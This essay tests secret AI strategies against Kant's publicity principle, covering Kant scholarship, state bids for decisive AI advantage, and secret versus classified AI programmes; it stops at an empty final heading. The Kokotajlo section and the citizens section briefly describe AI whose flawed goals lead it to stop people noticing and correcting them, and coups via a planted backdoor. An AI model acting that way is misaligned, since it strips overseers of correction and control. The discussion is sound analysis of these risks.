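# Kant's publicity principle as a test for secret AI strategies

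## Kant's publicity test and what it can show

The publicity principle is a test of political justice that the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) proposed in a 1795 essay on how states could end war. Under this principle, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the agent could not make public the rule it acts on. Kant meant it for rulers, peoples and states, and he used it to judge rebellion, broken treaties and attacks on growing neighbours. Political philosophers have since applied it to police work, diplomacy and freedom-of-information laws.

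Competition over artificial intelligence (AI) also involves secrecy. A government may run a classified AI programme, a company or state may hide the chips and data centres it uses to train its systems, and either may secretly seek a lead in AI large enough to impose terms on all other states. Kant's test offers a way to ask whether such secrecy is ordinary prudence or a sign that the plan wrongs somebody. The commentary on the test developed around older cases, so any verdict on AI has to rest on reasoning from Kant's text and his readers' interpretations of it.

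### The essay and its argument about law

Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace* in the form of a treaty. Six preliminary articles forbid practices that keep war going, among them standing armies, war debts and the use of assassins. Three definitive articles set the conditions for lasting peace, which are that every state should have a republican constitution, free states should join in a federation, and strangers should meet with hospitality abroad. Two supplements follow, then two appendices on the conflict between politics and morality. In Appendix I (translated by Ian Johnston in *On Perpetual Peace*, 2012), Kant lists three precepts of the worldly statesman: act first and find excuses later, deny whatever you have done, and divide and conquer. The statesman relies on these precepts but does not let anyone publicise them. In Appendix II, Kant turns this reluctance to publicise precepts into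 a test.

Kant starts with public law, which orders relations among people within a state and among states, and sets aside all its particular contents. He holds that what remains is the form of publicity. People can conceive of justice only as open to public proclamation, he argues, and rights come only from justice, so whoever claims a right must be able to make the claim in public.

Kant does little to defend the premise about justice, but one can see its appeal. If I have a right, other people have a duty, and a duty that nobody could ever learn of cannot guide anyone's conduct. Kant calls the resulting principle "transcendental", a technical term that Jonathan Bennett explains in the notes to his modernised English version, *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010). We accept a transcendental principle because something that is certainly possible, in this case justice, would be impossible without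 it, and not because it follows by ordinary deduction from secure premises.

Kant writes that where the rights of other people are involved, "every action whose maxim is not compatible ..." A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. Fully stated, it includes what the agent will do, in what circumstances and for what end, as in "When a promise becomes a burden, I will break it to protect my position." Kant adds that the principle is juridical as well as ethical, meaning that it concerns what people can claim from each other as a right as well as what a virtuous person would do.

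Kant thought the test very easy to use. He says that it exposes a false claim of right at once, as if by an experiment of pure reason, and that the principle is as certain as an axiom, which can't be proved and needs no proof. His commentators have been less comfortable with it. Lipping (2020), in *Kant and the Two Principles of Publicity*, quotes the Kant scholar Elisabeth Ellis, who found that there was no satisfactory account of Kant's formal principles of publicity, even though the general topic had become popular.

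### Self-defeat and universal opposition

Directly after the formula, Kant explains in one long sentence why a maxim that cannot bear publicity must be unjust. The first condition he gives is self-defeat, meaning that I cannot let the maxim be known without frustrating my own purpose, so I have to keep it a deep secret if it is to succeed. The second is universal opposition, meaning that I cannot avow the maxim publicly without inevitably rousing everyone against my plan. Kant infers that this resistance, which is necessary, universal and foreseeable a priori (by reasoning alone, without waiting to see what people do), can come only from the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone.

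The texts give conflicting evidence on whether a maxim must meet both conditions before we may call it unjust. *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* (Novak, 2025) reprints the German sentence, in which Kant joins the conditions with *und*, "and". But Novak also reproduces an earlier draft of the principle, which the Kant scholar K. R. Davis thought more illuminating than the published one. In the draft, a maxim conflicts with public law if I cannot announce it without making it impossible to act on, and Kant does not mention opposition. The published formula has only the vague word "compatible".

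However, a plan can be self-defeating when announced without being unjust. A food inspector who announces the day of a surprise visit ruins the visit, but nobody would conclude that the inspection was unjust. A restaurant owner with rats in the kitchen would object to the plan, but his customers would not. Kant's inference requires everyone to oppose the plan, because he attributes that universal resistance to the plan's injustice. Without universal resistance, self-defeat shows only that the plan depends on secrecy.

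Universal opposition alone has a different defect, which is that it may not stop the person who provokes it. Suppose a tyrant with an invincible army announces that he will take everybody's land. Everybody resists, and he takes it anyway. We have excellent grounds for calling his maxim unjust, but publicity did not defeat it, so it is compatible with publicity in the only sense the formula seems to allow. Kant knew that his test misses such cases.

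On the better reading, a maxim fails the test when disclosure would defeat it and would do so because everyone would have reason to resist. This reading fits the word "and" in Kant's formulation, and it rules out fewer maxims, but on firmer grounds. It is still an interpretation, and some of Kant's own examples fit it badly. It also leaves "everyone" unexplained. If "everyone" means the people now alive, a plan to enrich half of mankind at the expense of the other half would not provoke everyone's resistance, because the half that gained might well applaud.

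### What one discloses, and to whom

Kant's test applies only to the maxim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005, last revised 2021), an agent can pass without being able to disclose either the action or the actual motives behind it. Novak describes maxims as the agent's motivations or subjective principles, which does not clearly separate principles from private motives. The legal philosopher David Luban, whom Novak also cites, sets a harder test than Kant's, in which the agent asks whether he could still get away with the action if people knew about both it and his reason for it. A detective working under a false name could not reveal what he is doing this afternoon without ruining it, but he could perhaps publish the principle on which the police use false names. Whether a secret action passes Kant's test therefore depends heavily on how generally one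 words its principle.

The agent must be able to publish the maxim but need not actually do so, which is why the philosopher Onora O'Neill speaks of "publicizability". Novak calls this paradoxical, citing the political theorist Simone Chambers's point that an official can carry out the publicity test in private, even alone. Davis went further and charged that Kant's principle permits extreme secrecy and suppression in politics, but Lipping rejects this charge as misplaced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Luban thinks the best way to get officials to form policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that their policies will have to. This is good practical advice about institutions, but it goes beyond what Kant's formula requires.

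Most commentators who have taken up the question of who hears the disclosure think Kant had an ideal public in mind. On Davis's account, which both Novak and the Stanford Encyclopedia follow, this public consists of rational, disinterested people who consider the general interest. One reason to accept this is that actual publics are poor judges. They may cheer an unjust war or oppose a just policy out of prejudice. An ideal public also solves the problem of requiring opposition from "everyone". An impartial person will not approve a plan to plunder half of mankind merely because he belongs to the other half, so one can work out in advance that all impartial people would oppose it, as Kant's phrase "a priori" requires. *The Publicity Principle* (Luban, 1996) also contrasts Kant's democratic trust in the understanding of ordinary citizens with Plato's noble lies and with Machiavelli's view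 that deceit was a necessary tool of government.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out a difficulty with appealing to an ideal public. In Kant's examples, the people who learn of the maxim are rivals and rulers with their own interests and armies, and they defeat the plan by resisting it. An ideal public only judges the maxim, so its disapproval cannot make the plan fail. Kant never reconciles the impartial judge of his general argument with the wary neighbour of his examples. One can therefore run the test in two ways, by asking whether impartial people would all reject the maxim or whether exposure would in fact wreck the plan, and the answers can differ.

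The Stanford Encyclopedia, drawing on Luban, also distinguishes several readings of "publicity". The weakest is general knowledge, where each person knows the maxim or could know it. A more demanding reading is mutual knowledge, where each person also knows that the others know it. The richest is critical debate, where people examine the maxim together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia says this probably does not fit Kant's text. On that reading, if a maxim only has to be a proper subject for public discussion, the test excludes almost nothing. If the maxim has to win acceptance in an actual discussion, the result depends on who takes part.

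The difference between general and mutual knowledge matters in practice. Suppose each villager has privately found out that the mayor is selling off the common land, and each believes he is the only one who knows. Nobody acts. If someone then reads the deed aloud in the square, the whole village confronts the mayor by evening. If Kant's universal opposition means people acting together, it seems to need mutual knowledge. A remark in Appendix I suggests that even mutual knowledge may not be enough. Kant says that the cynical precepts of statesmen deceive no one, because everyone knows them already, and that the great powers are ashamed only when the precepts fail. So common awareness that states in general behave badly does not frustrate any particular plan. A plan could be frustrated if a particular state openly avowed that it was acting on such a precept now, against a particular people.

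Some readers give public debate a larger role in Kant's principle than the Stanford Encyclopedia does. A Turkish article, *Kant's Principle of Publicity*, contrasts a "monological" interpretation, on which the principle is a way of thinking that one person can carry through a priori, with a "dialogical" one, on which it refers to actual argument before the public. The dialogical interpretation draws on Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), where he defends everyone's freedom to address the reading public. The article finds a basis for both interpretations in Kant's philosophy, which is fair to his thought as a whole. But the monological interpretation has better evidence for the 1795 formula, because Kant describes the test there as an experiment of reason and the 1784 essay contains no such test.

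### Why passing proves nothing

Kant says twice that the test works in one direction only. Just after the formula he calls it merely negative, a means of recognising what is not right towards others. Later in the appendix he adds that we may not conclude that a maxim is just because it can bear publicity, since whoever has decisive power has no need to conceal his maxims. Being able to bear publicity is therefore necessary for a maxim to be just, but not sufficient. The openly greedy tyrant passes the test, as would any power strong enough to announce its aims without fear. Kant ends the appendix with an affirmative companion principle, for maxims that need publicity to reach their end, but he gives no examples of it and leaves its explanation for a later occasion.

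The publicity principle differs from Kant's better-known test, the categorical imperative, by which one should act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. Novak treats the principle as a variant of the categorical imperative, because a maxim that cannot bear publicity cannot be universal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as the equivalent for political maxims, except that the categorical imperative is both necessary and sufficient for permissibility, while publicity is only necessary. The categorical imperative also involves imagining everyone acting on my maxim, while the publicity principle involves imagining everyone knowing it. A person could will that everyone act on a maxim and still have reasons to keep his own quiet, so the two are less alike than calling one a variant of the other suggests. *Making the Ideal Real* (2016) finds in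 Kant a moral duty not to keep one's maxims secret at all, which goes well beyond the requirement that one could publish them.

### Kant's example of rebellion

Kant's first example, from the law within a state, is whether a people may rise against a tyrant. He concedes that the tyrant has injured the people's rights and that they do him no injustice by deposing him. But he says rebellion is still wrong in the highest degree, and he thinks the publicity principle is enough to show this without a long dispute about legal principles.

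Kant applies the test to rebellion by imagining the founding of a state. Before the people conclude the civil contract, they consider whether they would dare to publish their intention to rebel on certain occasions. If they wrote that intention into the constitution, they would be claiming lawful power over the ruler, who would then not be the head of state. If they insisted on both a head of state and lawful power over him, the state they want could not be founded. Declaring the maxim of rebellion openly would therefore defeat its purpose. Rebels would have to keep it secret, and so it is unjust.

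The ruler, by contrast, can openly declare that he will punish the leaders of every revolt with death, even if they believe he was the first to break the fundamental law. He can do this because his power is irresistible. Kant says we must assume this under any civil constitution, since a sovereign too weak to protect each subject against the others has no right to command them. If a rebellion succeeds anyway, the ruler becomes a subject again. He may not start an uprising to regain his throne, but he need not fear being called to account for how he governed.

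This argument is weak as a demonstration because it depends on two assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia identifies, that a head of state must hold absolute power and that no state can exist without such a head. Many existing states have constitutions that provide for the removal of a president. Kant could reasonably reply that removal by law is not rebellion and that some final authority must remain, whether a court or a parliament. But the argument would then rely mostly on a theory of sovereignty and little on publicity.

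Kant's argument also changes the purpose in question halfway through. The rebel wants to be rid of a tyrant, but in Kant's version publication frustrates the founding of a state, which is a different aim that people pursue at a different time. A rebel who announced his plans under an existing tyranny would fail because the police would arrest him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this kind of frustration comes from the balance of power and does not imply that an ideal public would disapprove. Impartial people might well side with the rebel, particularly since Kant grants that the people have been wronged and that the tyrant would not be. The rebel's maxim is therefore self-defeating when published, but there is no sign of universal opposition to it. Someone who requires both conditions should say that Kant's opening example does not establish its conclusion.

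The ruler's half of the example shows how much the test's result depends on power. If a maxim fails when publishing it would defeat its purpose, then the more powerful a despot is, the more maxims he can safely publish. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws this consequence and adds that Kant implicitly accepts it for relations between states. This does not make the despot just, because passing the test does not prove a maxim just, and Kant never infers that the ruler's threat is just from the fact that he can proclaim it. The problem arises with a weak ruler, who might provoke the rebellion he feared by proclaiming the same threat. His maxim would then fail, so the threat would count as unjust from him, though the test would not show it to be unjust from a strong ruler. Kant avoids this result only by claiming that a weak ruler has no right to command in the first place.

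### The secret article

Kant dealt directly with secrecy in law in one other place, the Second Supplement, "A Secret Article for Perpetual Peace", which he added in the 1796 reprint (Zhao, 2025, *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*). There he says that a secret article in dealings under public law is a contradiction with respect to its content. This follows from the argument of Appendix II, since a clause cannot be public if the people under it cannot know it. But an article may contain a secret with respect to the person who dictates it, because he might think it beneath his dignity to be known as its author.

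The only such article, Kant says, is that states armed for war shall take into account what philosophers say about the conditions of public peace. A government would look foolish asking its own subjects for instruction, so it should invite their advice silently, by letting philosophers speak freely and openly about war and peace. They will do so unless forbidden. The state must listen to the philosophers but need not put their principles above the opinions of its lawyers.

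Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Kant's secret article. Bennett calls the supplement a series of ponderous jokes. Among the scholars Zhao surveys, Arsenij Gulyga thought the article was only a jest, while Davis saw a serious intent behind the irony. Kant published his secret article, which suggests that he enjoyed the irony. Zhao nevertheless reads it as the start of a sequence in which rulers first let philosophers speak and quietly learn from them. Rulers then have to let every citizen speak, because a privilege for philosophers alone would reveal that the state needed teaching. Eventually, public discussion makes the laws in practice, though not officially, and rulers carry them out.

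Even if the supplement is a joke, it is a useful case for the two conditions. A ruler who wants good advice without losing face would defeat part of his purpose by announcing that the advice came from philosophers. If self-defeat were enough to make a policy unjust, Kant would be recommending an injustice. But nobody has reason to resist a ruler because he listens to philosophers. The first preliminary article of the same essay gives a contrasting case. There Kant refuses to recognise any peace treaty made with a secret reservation of some matter for a future war. A state that announced such a reservation at the signing would lose the treaty because every other state there would have good reason not to sign.

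## The case that a secret bid for decisive AI advantage is unjust

A government that secretly seeks decisive advantage through AI resembles a state that signs a peace treaty with a hidden reservation. The government deals with other states as though it accepted their rights while preparing to dictate new terms to them. A closer parallel is Kant's example in Appendix II of a large state that wants to absorb a small one. If the AI bid resembles that annexation in the respects Kant relied on, anyone who agrees with him about the annexation should condemn the bid too.

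### What a decisive advantage would be

A state has a decisive advantage in AI when its lead is large enough for it to impose terms on all other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The Kantian case does not require the advantage to be permanent, because a state that dictated to all others for five years and then lost its lead would still have wronged them during that time.

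Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, surveyed experts' public statements and named the belief in such a lead the "dominance doctrine". People who hold it expect AI systems to take over AI research. The best systems would then improve fastest, and a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. The leader would use its systems to develop weapons. Amadori and colleagues list possibilities such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. With these, the leader could stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, with little damage to itself.

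Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a lead of months in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could decide a war. Amadori and colleagues quote him along with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a nation that alone possesses superintelligence with the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Amodei makes the milder claim that democracies may be able to turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage.

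Many people doubt that anyone could gain and keep a decisive AI advantage. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, because its holder would need a series of demanding technical successes to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that rivals could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

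Doubts about whether AI would give a decisive advantage matter less to Kant's test than one might expect. The test concerns the government's aim, and a government can aim to dominate its neighbours with a tool that won't work. How the neighbours respond when they find out depends on whether *they* think the tool will work. Patell and Guest worry that rivals might take extreme action against a threat that turns out not to exist.

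### Known bids and published proposals

None of these writers documents a state secretly seeking decisive advantage through AI, so the Kantian case is about a possible policy and is not an accusation against any state. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no state is doing so, since a competent secret bid would leave them nothing to document.

A bid for AI advantage that a government declares openly is a different case from a hidden one, and some ambitions are public. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the best humans. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

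The closest things to a plan for a secret bid are two published proposals for state-led projects. In one, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading companies merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The United States then leads a coalition of democracies and, if necessary, enforces a ban on rival projects elsewhere. He suggests modeling the coalition on the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their resources to develop nuclear weapons. Other countries would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence offensively against them, provided they gave up their own projects. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, though he also calls the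 project the only sane option. He has a financial stake in his general view of AI, because he made his essays into the investment thesis of a $1.5 billion hedge fund (Goldman 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*).

Harris and Harris (2025) state the aim more bluntly in *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the firm Gladstone AI after more than a hundred interviews. They write that the right project could give the United States "a decisive – possibly permanent – advantage" over its adversaries. To gain it, the country would first have to delay China's progress and secure its own laboratories against theft, then build a superintelligence it can control. They say that offensive operations must be part of the project from the start and that America must extend its lead "by any means necessary". In the published version, rows of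 asterisks replace much of the passage on how to delay China.

Neither proposal hides the project's existence. Aschenbrenner recalls in a footnote that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, says that the country probably shouldn't repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Everyone Harris and Harris spoke to agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to escape China's notice. But a state can be open about its data centres and conceal their purpose. It could announce a programme for medicine and national defence without disclosing a plan to dictate to the rest of the world. Such a bid would still be secret in the sense that matters for Kant's test, because the state would be hiding its aim.

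### The large state and the small one

In Kant's example, a small state divides the territory of a larger one, which thinks it needs the connecting land to preserve itself. Kant asks whether the larger state may subdue and annex the smaller one, and supposes that it announces this maxim in advance. Either the smaller states would unite early, or other powers would fight over the prey. Either response would make the plan impracticable, which Kant takes as a sign that it is unjust. He adds that an injustice can be very great even when its object is small.

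Kant gives the large state a good excuse, that it says it needs the land to survive, but this changes nothing because its neighbours would resist anyway. Later in the appendix, he mocks politicians who think it trivial when a large state absorbs a small one, supposedly bringing the world closer to a greater good. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the free world is somewhat similar, though he would deny that he wants any state to be absorbed.

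Kant overlooks that the parties in his example resist for different reasons. The small states unite because the plan threatens them, and their resistance is good evidence that it would wrong them. The other great powers want the land for themselves, and their resistance does not show that the plan is unjust, just as a fight between two burglars over a house does not show that burglary is wrong. Before inferring injustice from resistance, one has to ask why each party resists.

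### Publishing the maxim of an AI bid

The reasoning in Kant's example can be applied to an AI bid, but the verdict is an inference from his text, since the literature on the test is about other cases. A maxim that includes "and we will keep this secret" fails at once, whatever the plan. A fairer version is: "Because we are not safe while others can challenge us, we will build AI strong enough to make every other state accept our terms, and then we will make them accept." The opening clause gives the bidder the same excuse that Kant gave the large state.

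Suppose the government publishes this while other states can still interfere. Harris and Harris, who want America to win, expect that if China merely noticed an American project, it would speed up its own and disrupt the American one in any way it could. They think this contest would most likely take the form of sabotage, but they do not rule out nuclear war. Patell and Guest suggest that rivals who feared for their survival, or feared being "trampled", might attack first, judging it worth the risk of nuclear war. A company's bid could provoke much the same fear, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

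Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would go to war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. These doubts are sensible in the world as it is, but they mostly no longer apply once the bidder publishes its maxim, because rivals can't call a programme harmless after its owner has announced that it will make them obey. Patell and Guest likewise think rivals may hold back because they don't know whether America would want to trample them, and publication would remove that uncertainty.

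The bidder could instead promise restraint, wait until it had the decisive advantage, and then break the promise. Patell and Guest raise this possibility about aggressive states to explain why honest promises are hard to believe. The plan also illustrates a maxim that cannot bear publicity, since the promise reassures people only as long as they don't know the plan.

Rivals would resist the plan, but its injustice only partly explains China's resistance. On Harris and Harris's account, China is a serious contender in the same race, so it may resist, like Kant's other powers, because it wants the prize itself. Better evidence of injustice comes from states with no prospect of winning, such as Kenya and Uruguay. They would have as much reason to object as China, because the bidder means to impose terms on them too.

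Kant's account of law among states explains what other states could object to. He says such law requires a publicly announced general will that assigns each state its rights. It must come from a free association of states, which, unlike a single state, does not rest on coercive laws. The holder of a decisive advantage would replace the general will with its own. Even if its terms were mild and it left all borders alone, other states would be independent only by its permission. This would wrong every other state, whether or not it could have competed, so the Kantian can claim that opposition would be universal and foreseeable.

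Allies complicate the claim that everyone would oppose the published maxim. Aschenbrenner expects democracies to join the American project, and they might well support it. But the maxim applies to every other state, including friendly ones. Even Britain and the United States, as wartime allies, agreed in Quebec not to use the bomb against each other, and an ally that read the maxim would want a similar promise. If the bidder made one, its allies would have less to fear, and actual opposition would no longer be universal. The Kantian would then have to appeal to the ideal public, whose members would not change their judgment because their own state was exempt.

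A defender might also say that no government would adopt such a crude maxim. It would instead adopt "We will stay far enough ahead in AI that nobody can coerce us", which it could publish tomorrow. If the government would stop there, it is not seeking to impose terms on anyone, and the Kantian case does not apply. If it also means to use its lead to close down other countries' programmes, the gentler wording omits part of its aim. Aschenbrenner's own plan falls between the two. In a passage from another chapter, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would get a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the benefits, and it would know that its only option was to accept. The terms are generous, but the plan relies on China having no alternative.

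No coalition formed to stop Aschenbrenner after he published this, but he is a private writer with no army, and foreign governments do not have to treat his essays as they would a White House announcement.

The Kantian case is less secure when it claims that publishing the plan would defeat it. Harris and Harris assume that China will know about the project from the start and will fight it, and they think America can win anyway: "There's no way out but through." If they are right, a strong enough state could publish its maxim and still succeed, as Kant admitted a power with decisive superiority could. But there are reasons to think that no contender has that superiority yet. Harris and Harris themselves say that American data centres contain key components that only China makes. A large share of the world's advanced chips also come from Taiwan. If a state tells the rivals and neighbours who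 supply its parts what the parts are for, they can easily stop it by withholding them.

### The citizens of the bidding state

A government may hide its bid from its own citizens as well as from rivals, and the two kinds of concealment need to be considered separately. Citizens pay for the project and live under the same public law as the officials who run it. They are not competing for the advantage, so greed would not explain any resistance from them.

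We can't count on citizens to resist for the sake of foreigners. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the country seemed to gain. A government might therefore expect support at home, and it could say that it keeps its plans secret only because rivals would learn whatever voters learn. This is a serious defence, and it works as long as the government is hiding nothing that threatens the voters themselves.

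However, the people who want these projects think that success would threaten the voters. Harris and Harris write that the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". They expect that security would keep the group in control small, and that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. That person could evade democratic restraints by deceiving or persuading others. Amadori and colleagues discuss "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system overthrows the existing political and military authority, perhaps through a backdoor that a single engineer planted.

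A bid that the government hides from its citizens therefore involves a further maxim: "A few of us will acquire power that you cannot take back, and you will find out when it is too late to object." The test gives a much clearer result here than it did for rivals. If officials announced this maxim, people who favour dominance abroad would oppose it along with everyone else, because they too would lose the ability to remove their rulers. They could resist by voting the government out or cutting off funding, and they would be resisting the injustice itself, which is the loss of their share in making the law.

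Officials could avoid this result by telling citizens what the project is for and who commands it, and withholding only the details. Both proposals partly do this. Harris and Harris want several people to sign off on major decisions, overseers who talk directly to the researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and a power to halt development. But they also recommend building far from cities, partly because municipal records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal critical details. Voters would have to trust someone else to tell them whether officials were withholding only details.

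### Kokotajlo's argument from consequences

Daniel Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion without using Kant in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first-named author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, objects to secrecy because of what he thinks it would cause. He is mostly concerned with secrecy by companies, joined by part of the US government. He guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after they first have it, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer while they use the system to automate their research.

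He thinks leaders would keep the project secret because they feared a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. But they would tell the White House even if their intentions were bad, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who already knew would consider the whistleblower a traitor.

The first harm he predicts is to safety. A few dozen people would check whether the AI could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some flaws in an AI's goals lead it to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He argues that a single such flaw could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its makers, and he expects a hurried project to produce a few. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system with the wrong goals that the people in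 charge believe is safe.

If he is wrong and the system does as its makers wish, the same few people will hold unprecedented power, which they could use to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a lesser temptation that is easier to imagine. Leaders who feared a trial for their reckless decisions along the way might ask their AI how to avoid one.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because it would set off a race, which would be won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. He expects the Chinese government to find out what is going on whether or not the American public does. He also says he had taken the concentration of power too lightly. He had wanted good people to get to AGI first, and now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse their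 position.

Kokotajlo would not publish everything, because he does not want terrorists to have the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system). He would have chief executives promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Companies whose systems passed certain benchmark scores would have to publish their best internal results, and would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. They would also publish a "safety case" explaining why they don't think they are endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. Kokotajlo thinks this would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety problem. He is less confident in these recommendations than in the argument for them.

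Commenters on his post raised some good objections. One thinks that the disclosures would speed up other American companies, which spy on each other less well than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, by pointing them towards the right research and helping them raise money. Another replied that people should judge the rules by their effect on the whole industry, since no company would want to disclose such things alone. Commenters also worried about misuse, and made some progress on it by suggesting small usage quotas for each researcher and human audits of a sample of the transcripts. One participant estimated a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would do net harm to spending on safety.

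The most far-reaching objection is that power will concentrate anyway. The commenter who raises it argues that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligence has the power, and that if developers went public, the government would take over the choice. No existing procedure can faithfully combine the preferences of all humanity, so an attempt to let everyone decide would leave the choice to whatever flawed process was available.

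If this objection is right, Kokotajlo loses much of his reason for openness, because the public would know what was happening but be no better able to prevent it. The Kantian case would survive, since it depends on whether the bidders could publicly acknowledge their maxim, not on whether doing so would make things go well. Conversely, if secret training turned out to be safe and its leaders gave up their power, Kokotajlo would have little left to object to, while a Kantian could still object that they had planned to subject people to that power without giving them a chance to refuse. But if Kokotajlo's prediction about espionage is correct, it strengthens the Kantian complaint on behalf of citizens, because when the main foreign rival already knows about a project, hiding its existence and purpose protects it mostly from the people at home.

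## The case that classified AI programmes are just if the rule allowing them is public

Kokotajlo objects to companies and governments hiding that an AGI project exists and what it is for. Someone can agree with him and still defend classified AI work, because most classified work hides neither its existence nor its purpose. Citizens know that their government has submarines and roughly what it would do with them, though they don't know where the submarines are. A government that ran its AI programmes this way would conceal designs, sites and dates under a rule that anyone could read. Kant's test applies to maxims, so the government passes if it could publish that rule without defeating the rule's purpose and without giving everyone a reason to resist.

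### Secret acts and secret rules

A detective working under a false name acts in secret. If the police also hid the rule that allows him to do so, that secret rule would seem to be exactly what Kant meant his test to catch.

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson proposed a similar rule in their book *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), quotes their criterion, under which a government may hide "the details of the policy, not the policy itself". The government must not hide that it is keeping the details secret, and citizens must have a chance to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. In Sagar's example, a government that wants secret prisons would need citizens to approve the general policy of having them, but would not have to discuss any particular prison. Voters might well approve the policy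 even if the prisons were unjust, so the criterion, like Kant's formula, can show that a policy is wrong but not that it is just.

Thompson also saw a problem with getting the public to approve secrets, and he named it after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Officials can't ask the public to approve a particular secret without revealing it, so they can never be certain that their decision would survive publicity. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, gives the natural answer that people can consent to the rule instead. At Time One, they decide democratically how much openness to give up and of what kinds. At Time Two, officials act in secret within those limits, and the people may not know whether they would approve. At Time Three, the people find out and pass judgment. If officials use this authority faithfully and submit to later review, Pozen counts it as a victory for democracy and more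 than a concession to practical necessity.

A government could publish a rule like this for AI: "We will conceal the designs, locations and timetables of military systems where disclosure would help somebody attack us, and we will tell you that we are doing so." An enemy who reads this learns only that the government is keeping secrets. The rule protects citizens, and other governments cannot object on principle because they keep the same kinds of secret. Publishing it would neither defeat its purpose nor provoke universal opposition, so it passes on any reading of Kant's two conditions.

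Rivals might object more strongly to a rule that let the government hide whole AI systems than to one about blueprints. Patell and Guest point out that an American promise of restraint could fully reassure adversaries only if they believed there were no highly capable systems they didn't know about. A rule allowing such systems to exist unannounced would make that belief unreasonable.

Legal scholars use a related distinction between shallow and deep secrets. Kitrosser (2007), in *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, defines shallow secrecy as secrecy that people know exists, though they don't know what it conceals. In deep secrecy, the secret's existence is also hidden. Pozen gives the example of an agency withholding photographs of detainee abuse. The photographs are a shallow secret if people know the agency is withholding them, and a deep secret if nobody suspects it has any such evidence.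 He treats these as the ends of a scale, and measures depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out.

How deep a secret is and whether it conceals an act or a rule are separate questions. An operation that nobody suspects is a deep secret, but it may fall under a public rule. A secret rule can be shallow. Under George W. Bush, government lawyers decided that the president could have Americans' communications monitored in ways that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act forbade. Leaks revealed the decision, but when Pozen wrote, the government still had not published the lawyers' analysis, so people knew that a legal opinion existed but could not read it. For Kant's purposes, this is worse than a well-hidden operation under a published rule, because officials withheld the principle they were acting on.

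Citizens are bound by many decisions whose content they dislike or never hear about. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches secret power through the content-independence of democratic authority, which means that a decision binds people because a legitimate body made it, whatever its content. This may help to justify secret acts by an authorised body, but it doesn't help much to show that secret rules bind citizens too, because they need to know what they authorised the body to do before they can tell whether it has overstepped.

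Pozen thinks that deep secrets violate Kant's principle in any case. He argues that a policy cannot be just if publicity would defeat its purpose, and that officials value deep secrets precisely because even a general description would compromise them. But a policy that publicity would defeat isn't necessarily unjust. Pozen himself mentions the surprise birthday party, a deep secret that wrongs nobody. His better argument is that people who keep a deep secret never have to give anyone their reasons. Everyone has cause to resist a rule that lets officials do things to them and never explain, so the rule would arouse universal opposition, which the surprise party would not.

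### Refusing to confirm or deny

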